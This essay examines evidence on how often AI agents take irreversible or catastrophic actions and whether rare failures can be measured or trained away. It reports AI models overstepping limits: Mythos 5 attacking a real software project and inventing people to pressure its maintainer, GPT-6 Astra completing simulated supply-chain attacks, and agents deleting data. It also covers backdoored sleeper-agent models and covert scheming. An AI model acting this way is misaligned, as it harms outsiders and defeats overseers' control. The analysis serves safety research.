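*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) has the best public figures on how often agents take irreversible actions. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls, the individual actions agents take through software, from customers who build on its models. Of these, 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80 per cent of all calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73 per cent appeared to involve a person in some way.

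The sample contains about 8,000 irreversible actions, but Anthropic didn't count how many were mistakes. If one in 1,000 were a mistake, the sample would contain only about eight. Anthropic also reports irreversibility and supervision separately, so the number of irreversible actions with no person involved could be anywhere from zero to 8,000. It would be about 2,200 if supervision were equally common for all actions.

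Claude classified the actions, and privacy rules prevented researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand. Irreversible actions are so rare that if Claude wrongly labelled one reversible action in 200 as irreversible, those mistakes would account for about 5,000 of the 8,000. A single tool call also may not show whether a deleted file has a backup. Most irreversible actions are far from catastrophic. An email can't be unsent, for example, but few emails cause serious harm.

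Anthropic's researchers found that a person was involved in 87 per cent of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on the most complex. In Claude Code, new users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions, and very experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with about 5 per cent for new users, so they seem to have been watching for trouble instead of checking every action. Watching this way works for mistakes that unfold slowly but is much less useful against a deletion that takes a few seconds.

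Claude Code also asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This suggests that it responds to difficulty, though Anthropic warns that it may not stop at the right moments. But a task's difficulty doesn't determine how much harm it can do. Deleting the wrong database, for example, takes one easy command. The study didn't test whether the agent asked more often before irreversible actions.

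Anthropic ran a much larger search, specifically for severe incidents, after Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. A misconfiguration had connected a supposedly isolated simulation to the internet. Anthropic scanned its records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. Claude found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar or worse severity.

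Four in 9.2 million is less than one in two million, but this figure is weak evidence of how agents behave when they have the opportunity to attack. All four incidents came from tests built by one outside partner. An agent that looks up a web page and an agent told to break into a network both leave signs of internet access, but only the second is likely to attack someone. The relevant rate is the number of incidents divided by the number of runs in which an agent with a hacking task could reach a real target. There must be far fewer than 9.2 million such runs.

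### Tests that measure destruction

Developers can build tests that control how many opportunities a model has to act destructively. OpenAI has tested whether its coding models avoid destroying data when given instructions such as cleaning up a folder. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports a score of 0.88 for that model, compared with 0.76 for its predecessor and 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex. OpenAI had noticed that its models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits the user had made during the task. It therefore added a simulated user who made conflicting edits during training, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone.

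That is a small piece of evidence that errors concentrate where data are rare. An agent that has mostly trained alone seldom encounters someone else's unfinished work, and may treat it as a fault to remove. A wrong action in that situation also destroys something a person wants to keep. But OpenAI didn't publish separate error rates for valuable and worthless files, so we can't tell from the scores whether errors were more common when the files were valuable.

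Some benchmarks score severity as well as frequency. In *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (2023), Ruan, Dong and colleagues had one language model simulate 36 sets of tools, such as banking and email, while another acted as the agent. They rated the results on a four-point scale for the likelihood and severity of harm. Even the safest agent failed in 23.9 per cent of the 144 cases, according to an automatic evaluator. The models are now old, and the researchers deliberately chose high-stakes tools, so the test had no ordinary tasks for comparison. A four-point scale also can't distinguish a serious loss from one a thousand times worse.

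*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent's average success rate hides how it fails. It found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability across 14 models. Its measures include whether an agent behaves consistently, whether its failures are predictable, how often it breaks constraints and how severe the violations are. These measures come closer to showing whether errors concentrate on catastrophic actions, since two agents with equal success rates can receive different scores for harm. To measure that concentration, a tester would also have to compare each agent's mild and severe violations with its opportunities for each.

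OpenAI's safety overview says that its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that lose data, in realistic workplace and browsing tests. OpenAI also ran a simulation on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that 34 of Astra's actions were flagged at severity level three or higher, or about one for every 1,600 tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Results from independent tests were less favourable.

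### The UK institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, had its own incident in July 2026 while giving agents a cybersecurity challenge inside a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, AISI counted a total of 19 unauthorised actions that agents took on the live internet against real people and organisations.

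| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project, where it would have reached everyone who used the project. Security researchers call this a supply-chain attack. Mythos 5 invented people to pressure the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

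These figures have a denominator, but they describe an unusual setting. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, to measure what the models could do. The task was to break into something, and the agents had few legitimate ways to do it. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. The instructions also didn't explain how the agents could use the internet, although OpenAI says the prompt identified the networks in scope and named several systems that were out of scope.

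The runs also weren't independent. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. The rate of nine runs in 43, or 21 per cent, therefore shouldn't be applied to other tests, let alone to ordinary use. The absence of incidents in the other five models' 44 runs isn't very informative either. Even if those runs had been independent, a true rate of 6 per cent would have produced no incidents about 7 per cent of the time.

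The agent behaved the same way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed, so the faulty prompt doesn't fully explain its behaviour. AISI (2026) then examined how much the model's alignment had contributed. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put models into simulated copies of the test. Mythos 5 often reasoned, invalidly, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

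Long runs include a summary of the agent's work so far. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the researchers edited this summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the attack rate didn't fall. The model also wrongly concluded that real people were simulated, but never gave a bad argument that simulated people were real. Random confusion should have produced some mistakes of both kinds.

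In Anthropic's own replays from one chosen point in the original transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of runs, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The 83 per cent applies only to runs that have already reached that point. If one run in 100 reached it, for example, the overall rate from this route would be 0.83 per cent. The comparison between models is more useful because they all started from the same point.

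### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

AISI then built scenarios to see whether GPT-6 Astra, before its release, would behave as earlier models had. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that language models simulated the whole environment, so no action could reach a real system. The scenarios offered plenty of opportunity for such behaviour, and AISI again switched off the model's filters against cyberattacks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

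Help Net Security reports that AISI also tried stricter instructions that limited the agent to a list of local systems, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets. Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

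The two newer models rank in opposite orders in OpenAI's tests and AISI's. Socket quotes OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time in one test, while Astra never did.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Serious flags in simulated coding tasks (Socket) | 73 | 34 |
| Went beyond the authorised target (Socket, quoting OpenAI) | 48% | 0% |
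| Completed a simulated supply-chain attack (Help Net Security) | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The results can all be correct, because Astra may behave better in most work and worse in a few situations that AISI knew to look for from earlier incidents. A developer with only the first two rows would have judged Astra the safer model in every respect. Capability could explain part of the difference in the last row, since completing a long attack takes skill and a weaker model might try and fail. But AISI also found that Astra attempted unauthorised attack activities at a higher rate, so skill at completing attacks isn't the whole explanation.

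AISI says the main weakness of its test is that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently because of them. An agent that attacks people it correctly believes to be imaginary hasn't shown that it would attack real ones. But Mythos 5 attacked real people and justified it with the belief that they were imaginary. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right for safety testing, but 29.2 per cent still isn't an estimate of the rate outside the laboratory.

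### Which kind of concentration the record supports

Little evidence supports the claim that agents err more often, per opportunity, when the stakes are high. Anthropic's study records opportunities for error but not how many led to errors. The accident reports describe errors but don't count the opportunities, and most of the tests lack a matched set of low-stakes tasks for comparison. The accidents suggest that many destructive errors happen during routine work.

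The evidence that errors are unusually severe is a little better, at least for agents with wide permissions. Grigorev's agent could have removed the duplicates one by one, and Crane's could have stopped and reported the credential problem. Each ran a sweeping command instead. Deleting everything is often the shortest solution to a messy technical problem, so an agent looking for an efficient solution may tend to choose commands with large effects. But people rarely publish accounts of agents that deleted too little, so these cases can show that such a tendency is possible, not how common it is.

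The evidence most strongly supports a form of selection in which an agent arrives at harmful actions while searching for a way to finish its task. Mythos 5 chose the software project because the permitted ways to finish its task had failed and it had begun trying forbidden ones, not because an attack there would do harm. People tend to forbid actions because they are harmful, so an agent that keeps searching after it runs out of permitted options will find a disproportionate number of harmful ones. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had also been stuck on impossible tasks. In both incidents, the errors were concentrated where the task was blocked, whether or not the model aimed to cause harm.

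Mythos 5 attacked during a test, left a visible trail and gained nothing beyond the task, unlike a hidden planner that waits for the most damaging moment. But its one-sided reasoning about who was real shows that something was favouring conclusions that let the task continue. Such an agent is dangerous mainly when completing the task conflicts with safety, and it could have a very good record on tasks without that conflict.

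### Imitation or training for results

Imitation can't easily explain why models differ so much in these attacks. They all learned first from human text, which includes plenty about hacking and deceit, yet Anthropic's replays produced an attack rate of 83 per cent for one model and at most 13 per cent for the others. Human writing probably taught them how an invented colleague might press someone to approve a change. Later training, which rewards agents for finishing hard tasks, seems a more likely reason for a model to keep using that knowledge after being told who would get hurt. Differences in capability may also contribute. None of these experiments included a model trained only to predict text.

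The accidents could be due more to imitation, because people make the same mistakes. In January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, deleted data from the main database server, thinking he was working on the spare one. According to the company's public account, several of the backups didn't work, and it lost about six hours of data. The PocketOS accident was very similar. If agents confuse live and test systems only as often as engineers do, they are copying a human failing, and we can't learn anything about residual errors from the accidents.

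Training for results could make the same accidents more common. Coding agents usually practise in copies of a computer that developers throw away after each task. Deleting everything and starting again does no harm there, and it may earn a reward if the final tests pass. Human administrators have learned, often from painful experience, that a server may hold the only copy of someone's work. OpenAI reduced destructive actions by putting a simulated user's work into the training environment, which fits this explanation because clearing up could then count against the model.

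## Can rare catastrophic failures be trained away or measured?

OpenAI made its coding agents less destructive by exposing them to a simulated user's work during training. Developers could try the same approach with every dangerous error they can think of, but they would still have to find the errors they hadn't thought of and check that training had eliminated the others. Both are hard when the errors are very rare.

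### What a clean test record can show

If a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in N trials is (1 − p)^N. This is about 5 per cent when p is 3/N, so a tester who has seen N trials without a failure can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/N. After 30,000 clean trials, the limit is one in 10,000. A limit of one in a million takes three million clean trials. One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/N, and two raise it to about 6.3/N.

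Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluations typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use answer billions a day. A model that fails once in 10 million queries has a 99.7 per cent chance of passing 30,000 test queries without a failure, but it will fail about 100 times in every billion queries once in use.

The limit also holds only for inputs like those in the test. In the invented example where 100 of 1,000,000 decisions are high-stakes, a random sample of 30,000 would include about three high-stakes decisions. Three trials without an error can't rule out an error rate of 63 per cent in such decisions. A tester could get a much lower limit by testing only high-stakes decisions, but would have to recognise them first, and many catastrophic actions are available in routine work. The trials must also be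 independent, because a tester may learn little more from 30,000 variations on one scenario than from a few runs of it.

### Redwood's injury filter

If sampling can't find rare failures, developers can search for them and train the model on what they find. Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research tried this in 2022 on a task simple enough for ordinary people to recognise a failure. They used injuries to fictional characters as a stand-in for catastrophes. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, which was not supposed to introduce an injury to any character.

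The researchers left the story-writing model unchanged and trained a second model, a classifier, to estimate how likely each new sentence was to involve an injury. The classifier blocked any sentence that scored above a cutoff, and any injury it let through counted as a failure. They trained its first version on 166,210 labelled passages, most of them harmless, from a fan fiction archive and the story-writing model.

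Contractors then wrote passages that contained injuries but that the classifier scored as safe. GPT-3 paraphrased these to produce more. Finally, the contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements. After each round, the researchers added the latest examples to the training data and trained a new classifier. The three rounds produced nearly 19,000 examples in all.

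They tested every version on 100,033 new passages, of which 2,447 contained injuries, and timed contractors as they looked for new failures.

| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed, out of 2,447 | 2 | 2 |
| Harmless passages blocked | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Average time to find a new failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a new failure without it | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
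| How often raters preferred the filtered sentence | 49.3% | 49.4% |

The filter made the stories hardly any worse, as the preference was close to the 50 per cent that would mean no effect on quality. But filtering took more computing time. The classifier rejected 50 to 60 per cent of the sentences the writer proposed, so the writer needed two or more attempts, on average, for each accepted sentence.

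Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary passages. The classifier already missed very few injuries because the researchers had set it to block anything with an estimated chance of injury above about 0.2 per cent. Such a strict cutoff was practical because a story can continue in many harmless ways, but an office assistant that refused a quarter of harmless requests would be much less useful.

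The test also could not have detected a modest improvement. A classifier with half the miss rate would have missed one injury on average instead of two, a difference that chance could easily produce. Two misses in 100,033 passages is a rate of about one in 50,000, but the 95 per cent upper limit on the true rate is about one in 16,000.

Training made failures only about twice as hard to find for people who were looking for them. Even after training, a contractor with the tool could produce a failure in under half an hour, whereas someone reading random passages would have had to check about 50,000 to find one. A low failure rate on ordinary inputs was therefore almost useless for predicting how easily a determined person could cause a failure.

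The team later said that its original announcement had been too positive and that it regretted giving a misleading impression of its success. It had wanted a system that never let an injury through, as far as anyone could tell, and had fallen well short. Training had not reduced failures on random passages, and flagrant failures remained. After about 40 minutes of work, one researcher wrote a sentence in which a character's eyes exploded and he died instantly. The classifier assigned it a 0.10 per cent chance of involving an injury.

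The problem lay partly in the training examples. The researchers had told contractors to get the score as low as possible, so the contractors mostly wrote borderline injuries, and the classifier was trained on few flagrant ones. It also hadn't learned much from the examples it had. With an ordinary cutoff of 50 per cent, it would have passed more than 99 per cent of a held-back set of tool-assisted passages, most of which contained injuries. The team suspected that much of the apparent improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the attacks.

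The classifier had only 304 million parameters, and a current model would understand the stories far better. The team came to regard the task as a poor model of the catastrophes it feared most. The classifier failed to recognise that someone had been hurt, whereas a takeover would require a system that understood what it was doing. But an agent that deletes a hospital's only records may also have failed to recognise what it was deleting, so the experiment is a reasonable model of that kind of error.

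Adversarial examples can work better when failures are common. The driving planner that trained on 50 generated crash scenes had been crashing so often that it had plenty of failures to learn from, and its improvement was easy to measure.

### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

A rare failure in testing can become common when conditions change. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, where Hilton works, therefore want to estimate the probability of failures too rare to appear in any sample.

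Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared ways to estimate how often a model produces a rare output, using small language models with one to four layers. The rare output was harmless, a particular token that the model seldom ranked first as the next token. The researchers drew the inputs from random distributions they had specified exactly. They ran the models about four billion times to find the true probabilities and chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They then had each method estimate these probabilities from about 65,000 runs, usually too few for ordinary sampling to produce the chosen token even once.

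Importance sampling methods estimate the probability of a rare event by drawing inputs from a source altered to make the event more common, then correcting for the alteration. If P(x) is the normal probability of input x and Q(x) is its probability under the altered source, each occurrence of the event counts as P(x)/Q(x) instead of 1. For example, if an event happens on one input in a million, a tester could make the inputs that trigger it 10,000 times as common. About ten of every 1,000 samples would then show the event, each counting as 1/10,000, so the estimate would be (10 × 1/10,000)/1,000, or one in a million.

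The other group, activation extrapolation, estimates the probability of a rare token from the model's internal activity, so no input has to trigger it. The tester runs ordinary inputs, records the activity near the model's output, fits a probability distribution to it, and calculates how much of that distribution would produce the token. For example, if a failure required an internal quantity to be at least six standard deviations above its average, and that quantity followed a bell curve, the chance would be about one in a billion.

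Both groups did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. Wu and Hilton argue that training a model to lower such estimates would extend adversarial training, which can correct only known failures. In principle, the estimates also include undiscovered ones.

These estimates can be badly wrong, however. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that an importance sampling method often finds no input that triggers the rarest outputs, and so estimates their probability as zero. A developer could easily mistake that zero for evidence of safety. Extrapolation tends to overestimate the probability of rare events, because activity inside language models contains outliers that the method doesn't handle well. The paper proposes breaking a rare event into a series of less rare stages and multiplying their probabilities. A one-in-a-billion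 event might consist of nine stages, each with a one-in-ten chance of occurring once the previous stage has occurred. A tester could measure each stage with a modest number of samples.

Later work uses more realistic tests. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) studies how often a model that usually refuses a harmful request will comply when asked repeatedly. For most requests in a standard harmful set, importance sampling with 1,000 samples gave results close to those from 10,000 ordinary samples. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts* puts the saving at 10 to 20 times. That is useful, but a 20-fold saving on three billion trials still leaves 150 million.

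The Alignment Research Center hopes to estimate the risk of rare failures with far less computation than sampling needs, by analysing how a network works. Its *Competing with sampling* describes a plan for adversarial training in which one model acts as a catastrophe detector for another. The plan has two main obstacles. A model smarter than the detector might fool it, and sampling is far too slow to measure catastrophes that are rare even on the inputs most likely to cause them.

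Knowing the structure of the model could remove the second obstacle. Suppose the detector reports a catastrophe only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If an analysis of the model shows that the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is one in 10^18. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes roughly three million samples, whereas sampling the catastrophe directly would take about 10^18. But if a single misunderstanding tends to cause all three conditions at once, the true probability could be close to one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate that assumes independence.

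The Alignment Research Center expects an explanation of a network to be as large as the network and possibly just as incomprehensible, so it wants an algorithm, rather than people, to use the explanation for this analysis. If finding the explanation took as much computation as training the network, the total computation would double, which the organisation considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

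So far, the results cover much simpler networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate a network's average output without running any inputs through it. They start with statistics of the inputs, such as their average and spread, and calculate how each layer changes those statistics. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each, this did better than sampling for the same amount of computation, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage grew as the event being estimated became rarer, which is useful for measuring catastrophic risk.

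But these networks were untrained, with random weights, and their inputs followed a bell curve. Nobody can write down a formula for the distribution of real users' requests. One critic on an AI safety forum thought that good estimates of very low probabilities might be impossible, but expected much simpler versions of the idea to help with adversarial training.

### Forecasting the worst case from a small sample

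Jones and colleagues look for a trend in ordinary test results and extrapolate it, without analysing the network's structure. Their method relies on the fact that a model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query that produced a safe answer in testing may still have a small chance of producing a harmful one.

The tester first estimates this chance, p, for each query in a test set, either by sampling many answers or by computing the model's probability of giving a particular answer. The tester then converts each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Using the ten highest-scoring queries, the tester fits a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed it, then extends the line to forecast the score of the worst query in 10,000 or 100,000.

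In an invented example, the worst of 100 queries produces the harmful answer once in 3,000 attempts (−ln p is 8), and the worst of 1,000 produces it 1.8 per cent of the time (−ln p is 4). The tenfold increase in queries has halved −ln p. If the line continues, the rate will be 14 per cent for the worst of 10,000 queries and 37 per cent for the worst of 100,000. A tester who had drawn one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would probably have seen no failures.

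Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using two Claude models and the base models behind them, which are close to pure imitators. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how bad the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000. Some errors were large, so the average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was equivalent to a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of a factor of about 250.

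The direction of the errors also matters, because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the simpler method. It also worked on multiple-choice questions about whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet would seek power or avoid being shut down, where its forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 in cases where no bad choice had been more likely than not during testing. Answers to such questions may not reflect what a model would do as an agent.

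The forecasts can show whether risk is concentrated in a few queries that almost always produce the harmful answer or spread thinly across many. Jones and colleagues found that the total risk could be high even when no single query was likely to cause a failure. However, the forecasts count harmful answers without weighing how much harm each would do.

The method assumes that later queries will come from the same source as the test queries, that attackers won't adapt to the model's answers, and that the top ten scores already show how the extreme cases behave. The researchers checked forecasts only up to 1,000 times the size of the test set, because checking billions of queries would have cost too much. Extending a smooth trend can't reveal a failure with a sharp trigger. If a model always misbehaves on one input in a billion but never on any tested query, the test results contain no sign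 of the failure.

### Failures that survive training

Sharp triggers of this kind are easy to create on purpose. Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to behave badly only when a particular trigger appeared. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the behaviour could survive standard safety training, and adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they looked safe in tests while keeping the bad behaviour.

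Training can lower a model's error rate while making the remaining errors harder to find, because it corrects only the failures that tests reveal. Suppose a model misbehaves on a trigger and on a range of similar inputs, and developers find the similar inputs but not the trigger. If they train the model to behave well on the inputs they found, it could learn to behave well everywhere or to misbehave only on the exact trigger. Both fit the new training examples equally well, and misbehaving only on the trigger may require a smaller change to the model.

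The experiment shows that finding no failures after adversarial training is weaker evidence of safety than finding none before it, because the training may have taught the model to recognise inputs that look like tests. The researchers built the behaviour into the model themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training would produce it.

Later work on behaviour that nobody planted is more encouraging about how far training can reduce failures. In experiments by Schoen and colleagues (2025), anti-scheming training cut the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent, even though the tests differed from the training. But that is still one in 250, and part of the improvement might disappear in real use, where models are less likely to suspect a test.

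Researchers can also look for hidden behaviour directly. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could examine the model's parameters and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. However, the aim affected the model's answers on many subjects, so it gave the teams much more to find than a single rare trigger would.

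### What the latest failure rates support

The rates given earlier for GPT-6 Astra show how far present systems are from justifying a near-zero claim. OpenAI's simulated coding tasks resemble ordinary work, so their rate of about one serious flag per 1,600 tasks is more relevant to everyday use, although a serious flag isn't necessarily a catastrophe. Even 54,000 tasks without a flag would only have supported an upper limit of one in 18,000 on the rate of serious flags.

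AISI's figure of 29.2 per cent, from simulations that gave Astra an opportunity to attack outsiders, rules out a near-zero claim for those conditions.

Anthropic reviewed 9.2 million transcripts and found four severe incidents, the lowest published rate. If the runs were independent and the review missed nothing, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate would be about one in a million. But most of the runs probably gave the model no chance to attack anyone. To support the same limit for runs in which an agent could do severe harm, a developer would need about three million independent runs of that kind without a severe failure. Even those runs would provide little evidence about the failure rate when an opponent chooses the inputs.
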